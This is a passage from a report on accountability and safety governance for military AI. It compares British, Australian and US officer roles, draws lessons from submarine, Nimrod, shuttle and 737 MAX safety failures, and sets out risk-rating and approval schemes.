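The value of the annual statement depends on the evidence behind it, which the directive defines only as "appropriate, auditable". For a navy with 40 AI projects, a useful file would probably list every project with its owner, its risk rating and the tests behind that rating. An auditor could then pick five at random and ask for the originals. A file of policy documents and training slides would also fit the directive's wording but would reveal very little about any system.

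It is also slightly unclear who vouches for the statement. The directive gives the duty to the organisation's executive board, but the ministry wrote in its 2025 summary that the RAISO submits it. Most likely the RAISO prepares the statement and the board approves it. If a statement turned out to be wrong, each could say they had relied on the other.

When a tool leaves its development team, knowledge of what it can't do is often lost. The handover rule addresses this problem. Suppose the procurement agency gives the Navy a tool for recognising small boats that the agency's engineers trained mostly on daylight images. The agency's RAISO must check that someone in the Navy will answer for the tool. The Navy's RAISO must accept the risk, and so has a reason to ask how the tool performs at night. Presumably that officer can refuse, but the directive sets out no procedure for refusing. The ministry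 expects more transfers from development to operational commands, and some organisations are setting up coordination groups to manage them.

RAISOs do not develop, test or certify AI systems, and they are not responsible for deploying them. The ministry calls the role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical." Local project owners manage most risks and pass the serious ones upwards. This division of work is defensible, because an admiral's signature would add little to a test report. But a particular system can still be dangerous when the RAISO has every process in place. The division also fits poorly with the handover rule, under which the officer accepts a system's risk without being responsible for assuring that system.

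The directive also requires an organisation to halt an AI system that poses unacceptable ethical risks, including severe harm, but does not name the official who gives the order. In an emergency, people might well turn to the RAISO, who does not control deployment.

Strictly speaking, the RAISO is an ethics officer. Two of the ministry's five ethical principles, on reliability and on mitigating bias and harm, cover much of safety, but technical hazards still go through the existing safety process. For large or ethically risky projects, the ministry recommends an ethics manager and suggests that the safety or quality manager could fill the role if competent and independent enough. Giving it to the safety manager seems sensible, because otherwise one person may learn that a tool performs poorly with certain groups of people while another works out what happens when it fails, without the two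 sharing their findings.

### What the RAISOs reported in 2025

After about a year, the ministry judged its work on responsible AI to be at a "formative stage". Over half of its organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority said they were not yet using AI. The RAISOs depended on ad hoc help from lawyers, scientists and cyber specialists, some of whom did it alongside their main jobs. This had worked for selected projects, but the officers saw value in dedicated teams, particularly in the larger organisations. Their biggest shared problem was a shortage of qualified people. They also had not finished turning broad policy into instructions for particular uses.

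The ministry was assessing itself, so its favourable findings deserve some caution. It concluded that its level of governance matched its level of AI activity, which is hard to reconcile with the part-time help and missing expertise it also reported. The summary gives no count of AI systems, incidents or halted projects that outsiders could use to check this conclusion. The ministry's admissions are more convincing, since it has little reason to invent a staff shortage, except perhaps to argue for a larger budget.

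### Responsible AI officers in units

The ministry also reported early success with responsible AI officers at working level, who have a clear route to the RAISO. It compared this arrangement to the military's safety and mishap programmes, in which someone in the unit collects reports of accidents and near misses and passes on the lessons. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed the same post. The officers would spread new guidance, teach colleagues what AI tools can and can't do, and report incidents to a higher authority. They would document users' mistakes as well as flaws in the software.

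These two sources shouldn't count as independent support for the idea. The ministry cites CSET's proposal and describes the post in nearly the same words. It does not identify the units where the idea succeeded or say what changed there. The comparison with mishap programmes is still good, because the first people to see an AI error are often in a unit and have no contact with the programme manager.

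Such an officer might help in cases like the chatbot error over the Chinese ship's cargo. Britain's directive excludes common office tools when the risk from their output is low, which is sensible for drafting a leave request. An analyst who uses the same tool to assess a ship's cargo is no longer exempt, but there may be no project, no senior responsible owner and nobody to inform the RAISO. A unit officer could notice this, or at least be the obvious person to ask.

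The staff time required depends on how seriously a service takes the post. If 200 units each release one person for half a day a week, the total is equivalent to 20 full-time staff. That is a small number for a large force, but half a day may not be enough in an intelligence unit that uses AI every hour. The usual risk with an extra duty is that it goes to the newest person, who does little more than file a monthly form. A commander who wants useful reports should choose someone colleagues trust and let that person contact the RAISO without asking permission.

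### Australia's accountable officers

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) assigns responsibility for each AI system to someone in an existing post, such as a capability manager, capability sponsor or design authority. This "Accountable Officer" is accountable for the system at its current stage of life. The officer documents and accepts the system's risks, limits and controls, and ensures that users are trained to supervise it. Before accountability passes to another officer, the current one must explain all this to the next, and the department must keep a record of the change. An officer can delegate work but remains accountable for it. A central Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre develops ways to check compliance.

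The advantage is that each system should have exactly one owner at any moment, someone with real power over its design, budget or use. Australia's accountable officer is one of the people who run the project and so may be under pressure to deliver on time, whereas Britain's RAISO works alongside them.

Stages are also less distinct for AI than for a ship or a radar. If sailors use version 6 of a model while engineers train version 7, the system is in service and in development at once. A capability manager could answer for version 6 and a design authority for version 7, but someone still has to decide when to replace one with the other. Systems shared with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, raise a similar difficulty because the agency applies its own AI framework. The department has published the rules but no results, so it is too early to say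 how officers handle such cases.

None of the three countries has published figures showing which arrangement prevents more accidents. On the evidence so far, a mixture looks best. People in existing posts should be responsible for the decisions, because they control the money, the design or the ship. A senior officer in each service should make sure that someone is responsible for every decision, and settle disputes. A central office should write the common rules and lend out specialists. A small ministry should rely more on the central office, because if it had ten AI specialists and spread them over 17 organisations, at least seven would have none.

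### A table of duties for one system

Whichever mixture a service chooses, it can check the result by writing down who owns each decision about a real system. Take an invented example, a tool that labels small vessels on a warship's cameras as fishing boats, patrol boats or unknown, and warns the crew about possible threats:

| Decision | Accountable person | Whose work it relies on |
|---|---|---|
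| Which harms the tool must avoid, and in what waters and weather it must work | Captain Dunne, requirements | Ships' crews and lawyers |
| Whether the training data covers those conditions | Dr Lamb, chief engineer | The supplier |
| Whether the tests are good enough to support a fielding decision | Ms Farrow, head of testing | Trial crews |
| Whether to field the tool despite its residual risk | Rear Admiral Hollis, fleet capability | Farrow's report |
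| Whether the list of known vessels is up to date | Lieutenant Commander Voss, fleet intelligence | Analysts, and ships that report errors |
| Whether a ship uses the tool on a given patrol, and in which mode | Commander Price, the ship's captain | Officers on watch |
| Whether a new version replaces the old one | Mr Penrose, programme manager | Lamb and Farrow |
| Whether to suspend the tool across the fleet | Commodore Greaves, fleet operations | Responsible AI officers on the ships |

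Each decision in the table has one owner, though many people contribute to it. The navy's senior AI officer maintains the table but owns none of the decisions. The last row covers switching the tool off only for the rest of the fleet, because a crew can switch it off on its own ship without asking anyone.

The table should list names as well as posts, because people change jobs. If each of these eight officials stays in post for two years, one of them will be replaced every three months on average. Each successor should sign for the row after a briefing from the outgoing official, and each row should name a deputy to cover periods of leave.

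A blank cell is the easiest gap to find, but a filled cell can also be a gap. "The data team" is a gap because no individual in the team has to act. A supplier's name is also a gap unless the contract gives the supplier the duty. In this table, the misunderstanding before Minab over who would catch stale data would appear in the row for the list of known vessels, with the supplier's name where Voss's should be.

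The office listed as responsible may also have closed. The DoD Inspector General's 2024 evaluation of AI governance at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) found over 60 official documents that still listed as their owners the four bodies that had merged into the CDAO two years earlier. The new policies being drafted at the time would have replaced or cancelled only six of these documents.

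Double ownership is obvious when one cell contains two names, but much harder to see when two rows describe the same decision in different words. The DoD Inspector General found such a case. The CDAO was responsible for "digital infrastructure" that supports AI, and the department's chief information officer was responsible for information systems. Each description looked fine by itself, but the two offices disagreed about what "infrastructure" covered, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped.

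Reading the table won't reliably expose that kind of overlap, so the senior AI officer should test the table on a specific event. Suppose the supplier sends version 7 late on a Friday and reports that it fixes an error with fishing boats. Everyone named in the table writes down, without conferring, who decides whether ships install it before Monday. If they all write Penrose, the row is clear. If Penrose writes his own name and Greaves writes hers, because she thinks of an update at sea as a fleet operation, the decision has two owners. If each writes the other's name, it has none. The navy could then give the whole decision to one of them, or split it so that Penrose decides whether the version is fit to install and Greaves decides when each ship installs it.

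## Giving safety officials independence from programmes

In the table of duties for the vessel-recognition tool, Ms Farrow decides whether the tests are good enough to support fielding, and Mr Penrose, the programme manager, has to deliver the tool on time. If Penrose also writes Farrow's annual appraisal and pays for her trial crews, he can put pressure on her without making a threat. If he remarks in the last week of a late project that the remaining night trials look unnecessary, she will know which answer he wants.

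A programme manager can be honest and still judge safety badly. He sees the effects of delay every day, in idle contractors and complaints from the fleet. An accident is unlikely and would come in some later year, when he will probably have another job. He should still have a say in safety decisions, because he knows the system better than almost anyone, but those decisions should also need the approval of someone who is not responsible for the schedule. Most of the evidence for this comes from submarines, aircraft and spacecraft, and much of it from accidents.

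### How the US Navy certifies its submarines

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told a congressional committee that the Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and seawater entered the engine room. In this account, spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice then blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks, so the Thresher could not rise.

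The shipyard had already had a warning about the Thresher's joints. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the yard, workers checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the checks did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent were substandard, but the schedule limited how far anyone followed up the finding. If the rest were no better, more than 400 bad joints may have gone to sea.

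The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the loss. SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of the submarine and make sure that it can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy identifies the structures and parts that matter for flooding and recovery, and applies SUBSAFE's requirements only to those.

Three separate offices share the decisions inside that boundary:

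- **The programme manager** controls cost, schedule and performance, and must make the submarine comply with the requirements.
- **The technical authority** sets the standards and decides whether to allow a departure from them. Its members are engineers with a formal warrant to make decisions in one subject. Other fields call such a body an independent technical authority, meaning engineers outside the programme whose approval it needs.
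- **The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office** manages SUBSAFE and audits every organisation that does SUBSAFE work, including contractors.

When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official. The other two offices must attend and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until somebody resolves the problem, and the official must hear dissenting opinions. A second review follows the trials, before the submarine may operate without restrictions.

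The executive in charge of submarine programmes certifies new submarines, so the final signature stays with the side of the organisation that has to deliver them. This executive is less independent than a wholly separate regulator would be, but the important safeguard seems to be that the executive cannot sign alone.

SUBSAFE is also unusually strict about evidence. The Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", such as weld forms, pressure-test results and records of the materials used, signed by the people who did the work. Sullivan said that without such evidence there is no basis for certification, however well somebody did the job. The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. If a worker later opens a system inside the boundary, "re-entry control" requires a new record of the work and who tested it.

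In a certification audit, the auditors sample one submarine's records and installed equipment. In a functional audit, they examine an organisation and watch its people at work. Functional audits cover the Navy's own headquarters as well as shipyards. The distinction is useful because a yard with excellent procedures might still repair one submarine badly, and a yard that has just repaired one well might have procedures that will lead to a bad repair next year.

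### The evidence that SUBSAFE worked

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. In the 40 years before Sullivan testified in October 2003, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank with 99 men in May 1968. The Navy had not certified the Scorpion under SUBSAFE, and by the time of his testimony it had never lost a submarine that it had certified.

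A difference this large is unlikely to be luck. SUBSAFE probably explains much of it, but submarines also changed a great deal over those decades. The earlier average includes primitive boats from the First World War, so the rate of loss may already have been falling before 1963. Sullivan's own office set SUBSAFE's technical requirements, which gave him a reason to present it favourably. He also said that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of the Scorpion. If he is right, that loss doesn't count against the programme, but it shows that a service that chooses a narrow scope leaves some risks uncovered.

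Sullivan acknowledged that by the mid-1980s, after two decades without losing a certified submarine, audits and a senior review group had found complacency and a lax attitude in SUBSAFE. People had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy set up the independent safety office only in September 1985, to tighten compliance, so separating the three roles cannot explain all of SUBSAFE's good record. The lapse also suggests that a safety organisation needs outside inspection most when nothing has gone wrong for years.

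### How the Nimrod's safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. This happened even though Britain's Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

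The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review of the loss. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

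Three organisations each had a chance to catch the fault:

1. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and it deliberately did not tell its customer how many. One of the open hazards was the fire risk from the hot pipe.
2. The ministry's project team gave the job to a fairly junior person and did not read BAE's reports carefully. When it dealt with the remaining hazards itself, it rated the fire risk "tolerable".
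3. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

QinetiQ was a separate company with an explicitly independent role, which made matters worse because the project team could take comfort from its signature. All three organisations also assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in.

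Reorganisation added to the problem, as did years of cuts at the ministry from 1998. Its logistics organisation had a target of reducing costs by 20% in five years. A 1998 report had warned that shrinking resources and growing demands could threaten safe standards. According to Haddon-Cave, the people responsible for airworthiness (an aircraft's fitness to fly safely) came to put business targets first.

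*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen faults in military safety cases generally, several of which would be easy to repeat with AI. Consultants who had never seen the aircraft wrote documents too long for anyone to use. These documents gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but not whether the argument was sound. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew that its safety case existed.

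He still thought safety cases invaluable, but proposed renaming them "risk cases", because a team that sets out to prove a system safe will usually conclude that it is. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, keep them short and give front-line crews a major role. He also recommended an article by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York. Kelly observed that a good case needs one person to build the argument and another to attack it, and that the second skill is often missing, which means that even a fully independent safety official may lack it.

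### The Military Aviation Authority

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to Toy (2014). On 1 April 2010 it created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates air safety across the three services and the procurement organisation. Two years later, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* compared what the ministry had promised with what it had put in place.

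The authority's head is a three-star officer, equivalent to a lieutenant general, who reports to the ministry's top civil servant. He has the rank to argue with the people who own the aircraft, and none of them writes his appraisal. The authority writes the airworthiness rules, audits compliance and can order immediate action on an aircraft type. Engineers in airworthiness posts may contact it directly, bypassing their own chain of command. This arrangement needs almost no resources, and it lets a worried engineer report a problem without first persuading his boss.

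The ministry was less generous with resources. It agreed in principle to Haddon-Cave's request for a ring-fenced budget, but left the authority to compete for money in the normal planning process. The MAA External Audit Panel found that the authority had never been fully staffed. The authority could not make full use of its database of accident and incident reports because other work came first. Haddon-Cave had also wanted the authority's offices to be well away from the organisations it regulated, but most of the staff went to Abbey Wood in Bristol, the headquarters of the procurement agency.

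One of the four rejected recommendations would have moved the job of releasing aircraft into service from the armed services to the authority. There is a fair argument for leaving it with the services, since the service that flies an aircraft should answer for the decision to fly it, and a regulator that approves each release may become reluctant to criticise it later. But the authority now has to intervene to stop an aircraft that, under the proposal, would have needed its permission to enter service.

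The audit mostly measured whether the ministry had set up what it had promised, and did not compare accident rates before and after 2010. It therefore shows that a defence ministry can build an independent regulator within two years, but provides much less evidence of how many lives the regulator saves.

### Columbia and the burden of proof

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which could have shown that the shuttle was in danger. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without them. Tillipman criticised the same reversed burden of proof in US policy on military AI.

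The accident board wanted an independent technical authority with complete control over specifications, requirements and waivers, and a separate safety organisation with its own line of command, Spaceflight Now reported. According to NASA, the board said the authority should have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost", wording that was stricter than the Navy's practice. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told Flight International that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

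*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the shuttle had accumulated over 3,000 waivers, for a little over 4,000 components whose failure could have destroyed the vehicle. When a rule has that many exceptions, a manager can learn very little from it about which exception might kill the crew. SUBSAFE allows waivers too, but the engineers who own the standard have to approve them, and Sullivan said that they treat waivers as exceptions.

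Before the accident, NASA had safety staff, and its organisation charts showed independent safety offices. But the shuttle programme paid for much of the staff's work, so its budget affected how much safety support it could buy. One official held safety posts for the programme, his space centre and headquarters at the same time, so on some questions he was checking his own work.

### The 737 MAX and checking by the maker

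Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had certified the aircraft, but US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA had good reason to delegate, because Boeing had far more engineers who understood the aircraft, and the FAA could not have hired enough people to repeat their work.

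Both 737 MAX crashes involved software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. A congressional inquiry found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and concealed the software's existence from pilots, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Business Jet Traveler reported that Boeing had also misjudged how quickly pilots would respond. The inquiry blamed the FAA's oversight too. Democratic staff wrote the inquiry's report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, so it is not a neutral source on how to divide the blame.

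The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of the 737, by amending an existing certificate, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Reviewing only what has changed saves a lot of work, but a regulator can do it only if the maker explains what has changed and why it matters. A defence service that approves version 7 of an AI model as a small change from version 6 depends on its supplier in the same way, and the supplier may not fully know how the new version differs.

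A defence service will have to delegate some checking to AI suppliers, for the same reasons the FAA does. To limit the damage, its own staff should choose which claims to examine closely and should see the original test results before anyone summarises them.

### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have doubted that any of these arrangements could be enough. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he developed normal accident theory, which holds that two properties make a system prone to accidents nobody can foresee. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in unexpected ways. The other is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part reaches the others too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems with both properties, and that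 people should not build such systems if an accident would have terrible consequences. The political scientist Scott Sagan later applied the theory to American nuclear weapons and added that organisations have reasons to hide their near misses, which makes it harder to learn from them.

Perrow was particularly sceptical of extra safeguards, because each one adds complexity and encourages people to take more risk. Dulac and colleagues give the example of an experimental reactor in Michigan where, in 1966, a piece of metal added for safety broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. A safety office can fail in a similar way if the programme's engineers check less carefully because they expect somebody else to look. Each organisation that handled the Nimrod's safety case could assume that another had read it.

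A rival group of researchers studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous operations with few accidents, mainly aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this to leaders who put safety and performance first, junior staff with the authority to act in an emergency, constant learning, and backup equipment and staff. On a carrier, for example, the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. If these researchers are right, a defence service can achieve a very good safety record through good organisation.

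Dulac and colleagues argue that the two groups studied different kinds of system. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart, so they have time to correct mistakes, and carrier technology had changed slowly for decades. The high-reliability researchers themselves said these organisations worked with "nearly full knowledge" of the technology. Their success is therefore weak evidence about systems that nobody fully understands. The critics add that the researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when bad weather was a good enough reason to cancel flying, whereas in combat safe landings compete with the mission.

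Leveson and her co-authors don't accept Perrow's conclusion either. Engineers can remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling between parts, and none of these has to add complexity. Leveson has her own method for doing this, so she and her co-authors are not neutral judges, but their criticism of both camps looks sound. It implies that an independent safety official should be able to make a programme slow a tool down, or cut the automatic link between a recommendation and a launch, because these changes make the system itself less prone to accidents. Perrow's objection still has force against an official who only adds another signature.

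The Minab strike fits Perrow's description fairly well, since the error passed through a fast process in which no single part broke down. An inspector who tested only the software might have approved it. A safety official for AI therefore needs authority over the whole process, including where the data comes from and how much time users get to check it.

### What carries over to AI

Submarine designs are stable and the physics of water pressure is well understood, so a joint that holds at test pressure is good evidence that an identical joint will hold. But an AI model can fail outside its operating envelope, and engineers have no agreed standard for how many test images, in what conditions, would be enough. A test record for an AI model is therefore weaker evidence than a weld record, even when both are complete and accurate.

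The lack of standards is a poor reason to wait. The Navy issued its first certification criterion in December 1963, eight months after the Thresher sank, and changed it 37 times over the next 11 years before collecting the results in a manual. A defence service could start with a rough AI standard in the same way, as long as one body owns the standard and records why each change was made. If each programme writes its own standard, nobody will be able to compare results across programmes.

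Frequent updates are a harder problem, and a narrow scope is probably the best answer to it. Suppose a navy has 40 AI tools and the suppliers change each one six times a year, which makes 240 changes. If an independent engineer needs 15 working days to review each change and works 200 days a year, the navy needs 18 engineers who do nothing else. Now suppose that only eight of the tools can influence a decision to fire, or steer a vessel close to another country's waters. Reviewing all 48 of their changes takes four engineers. A fifth could spend two days on each of 100 changes to the other tools, chosen at random. (The numbers are invented, but any service can put in its own.)

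An AI equivalent of SUBSAFE might aim to keep the force from attacking the wrong people and to ensure that a crew can take back control when the tool goes wrong. The technical authority should decide which systems the safety requirements cover, because a programme that decides for itself will tend to conclude that it is exempt. For chatbots, the authority has to decide this separately for each use.

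Re-entry control carries over particularly well to AI, because a new version of a model is like a repair inside the submarine's boundary. The old approval should not cover the new version until somebody has recorded exactly what changed, who approved the change and which tests the team repeated. The service needs the supplier to tell it about every change, including changes to a model that runs on the supplier's own computers.

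The engineering practice of adding backups does not transfer well to AI. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. Three engines protect passengers only if they fail for different reasons. A navy could make the same mistake by having one AI model check another that learned from much the same data. The checking model may well be useful for finding errors quickly, but its agreement is weak evidence that the other model is right.

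The largest difference is probably the pressure of war. In peacetime the Navy can keep a submarine with a safety problem in port until someone fixes it, but an official who withdraws a warning tool during an attack could get sailors killed. Independent staff should therefore be able to restrict a tool without withdrawing it. For instance, they might let it warn of missiles but not identify small boats at night.

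### Five tests of real independence

The accidents suggest five things to check, since each of them involved someone whose title implied more independence than the job gave him:

| Test | What to ask | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Does anyone who must deliver the system appraise the safety official or choose that person's next post? | A shuttle safety official worked for the programme and for the offices overseeing it |
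| Budget | Can the programme cut the money for safety work? | The shuttle programme bought its safety support |
| Expertise | Could the official's own staff find a serious fault that the programme had missed? | QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it |
| Access to data | Can the staff get original test results without the programme's permission? | BAE kept quiet about open hazards, and Boeing withheld information from the FAA |
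| Power to stop | If the official refuses, does the system stay out of use until someone more senior overrules the refusal in writing? | Shuttle managers could turn down the engineers' request for pictures |

An official needs to pass all five, because failing one can undermine the others. An official with the power to stop a system may never see a reason to use it if the programme decides what data he sees. A skilled engineer with all the data can only complain if the programme is free to ignore him. Expertise is the hardest to provide. A minister can change a reporting line in a week, but training people takes years, and they could earn more working for a supplier.

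The American offices described earlier would struggle to meet the requirements on this list. The Responsible AI Division is short of staff and answers to the under secretary who convenes the Barrier Removal Board. Britain's RAISOs are senior enough, but each works for the organisation that runs the projects. The US operational test office is separate from the programmes and reports its findings, but these can't keep a system out of service. None of these offices or officials was set up as a technical authority for AI, so a service that wants one should not assume it already has one.

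The navy could fix this fairly cheaply for the vessel-recognition tool. Farrow moves to a technical office under the navy's chief engineer, who appraises her performance. The navy sets the budget for her trials at the start of the year, and Penrose can't spend it on anything else. The contract requires the supplier to send its test results to both of them on the same day. If Farrow refuses to approve version 7, it stays ashore, and Penrose can appeal to an admiral, who must give written reasons for overruling Farrow.

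Independence gives Farrow a reason to be too cautious, just as Penrose's deadline gives him a reason to be too bold. People will blame her if she approves a tool that causes an accident, but they will rarely notice if a ship sails without a good tool because she was slow. The navy can correct for this by setting her a time limit, perhaps five working days for an urgent change, after which the case goes to the admiral automatically. Her silence should never count as approval. She should also have to say which hazard worries her and what evidence would change her mind, so that Penrose knows what to bring.

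The organisation can also check when the safety official last stopped something. In a service that updates each of its 40 AI tools several times a year, five years without a refusal would be surprising. Programme teams may be unusually careful, or they may fix faults early because they expect her to look. More likely, she can't see the faults or doesn't feel able to object. A few private conversations with her staff should show which explanation is right.

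## Rating risks and setting who may accept them

Even an independent safety official can't examine everything equally closely. A navy might use one AI tool to steer an armed boat and another to sort leave requests. The same checks for both would be either too light for the boat or far too heavy for the leave requests. A risk rating should therefore determine how much evidence a team must produce and how senior an official must be to accept the residual risk. The US standard rates individual hazards, and the British directive rates each use of AI.

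### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

MIL-STD-882E, the US system safety standard, gives the services a common method for finding, classifying and reducing hazards, meaning conditions that could cause unintended harm. Edition E dates from May 2012, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current text to September 2023. It still seems to be the latest edition, since EverySpec lists nothing newer and the Department of the Air Force (2026) cited it in a safety supplement in May. Slides published by NDIA (2024), a US defence industry association, describe a review that found 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force would prepare a successor, edition F, if the services' working group recommended it.

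A team first rates how bad the outcome could be:

- **Catastrophic:** a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- **Critical:** a permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million or more.
- **Marginal:** an injury that costs someone at least a day's work, or a loss of $100,000 or more.
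- **Negligible:** anything less.

The team then estimates how likely that outcome is. The standard describes the levels in words, and its appendix adds example figures. If a team applies those figures to the life of one item, the matrix looks like this:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
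| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone is never rated Low, however unlikely it is. The team has to eliminate the hazard or change the design so that the worst outcome is less severe.

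In the usual American arrangement, the service's top acquisition executive accepts High risks. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, accepts Serious risks, and the programme manager accepts Medium and Low ones. A representative of the users must also agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. These decisions must be made before the system exposes people to the hazard.

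The matrix rates both one death and several hundred deaths as catastrophic, and its severity scale has no category for escalation. An AI warning tool that might kill one sailor could therefore get the same rating as an AI tool that might help start a war. A service should probably add a separate category for escalation and refer any risk in that category to the minister, whatever its estimated probability.

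### Grading software by how much it controls

MIL-STD-882E doesn't rely on probability alone for software. A pump of a common type has a record of failures, but most military software is specific to one system, so past failures elsewhere say little about the next one. The standard instead asks how much control the software has and how severe a failure could be. Together these set how much engineering work the team must do. For a failure that could kill, the grades work like this:

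| Control category | What the software does | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance to step in | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or tells an operator to act at once | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
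| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information that an operator uses in making decisions | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no part in any hazard | None |

If a team skips the work for categories 1 or 2, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. Skipped work in category 3 counts as Serious, and in category 4 as Medium. This is a good rule for AI, because a more senior official must then make the decision when evidence is missing.

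The categories fit decision aids less well. A targeting tool looks influential if an analyst compares its advice with other sources, but it has much more control in practice if the analyst has 17 seconds per target and nearly always agrees. The code is the same in both cases, so a team has to watch people use the tool before choosing its category. Analysing code also reveals little about a machine-learning model, because the model learns its behaviour from data.

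### Britain's ethical risk ratings

The UK Ministry of Defence rates each use of AI, so one chatbot can have a low rating for drafting letters and a high one for assessing intelligence. Teams consider impact and likelihood together and choose one of five ratings:

| Rating | Who oversees approval |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |
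| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |

Many AI tools cost too little to reach a senior committee under ordinary spending rules. Under the AI directive, a cheap project can still go to ministers if its ethical risk is high enough. For any AI component rated major or above, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get that choice agreed at the appropriate level.

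The directive recommends, but does not require, that teams base the level of approval on residual risk, which it defines as the risk with safeguards "in place and working as intended". This definition lets a team lower its risk rating, and with it the seniority of the person who approves the project, by listing safeguards it has not yet tested. The American standard includes a step for verifying that safeguards reduce the risk, and British teams would benefit from adopting it.

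Projects go to the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit if they use AI to help deliver physical force, or if they are novel or contentious. For weapons, the wording could mean every one that uses AI, or only those whose risk rating already calls for top-level ownership. The first reading is safer, because the unit would then also see weapons that their own teams had rated as moderate risk.

The duty to halt development or deployment applies when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is occurring, or a catastrophic risk is present. The team must stop safely, which matters for a system that protects people. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds has to stay out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The threshold for halting is very high for a first response to trouble, so a crew that notices odd behaviour should be able to restrict a tool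 well before anyone can show that severe harm is imminent.

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow systematically reviewed the directive's requirements and grouped the difficulties of applying them into eight areas. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, these include whether evidence and arguments are adequate, how teams manage the evidence, how people and AI interact, and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow concluded that the directive is a good foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills to support it.

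Their study analyses the directive's text, so it can show where a requirement is hard to interpret, but not how often projects have got a rating wrong. Its findings match what the ministry's senior officers reported in 2025 about missing expertise and unfinished instructions. Some of the missing guidance now exists. *Supporting Resources*, a list for people who work on military AI ethics, includes an ethical risk assessment toolkit from the directive's second part.

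### Legal review of new weapons

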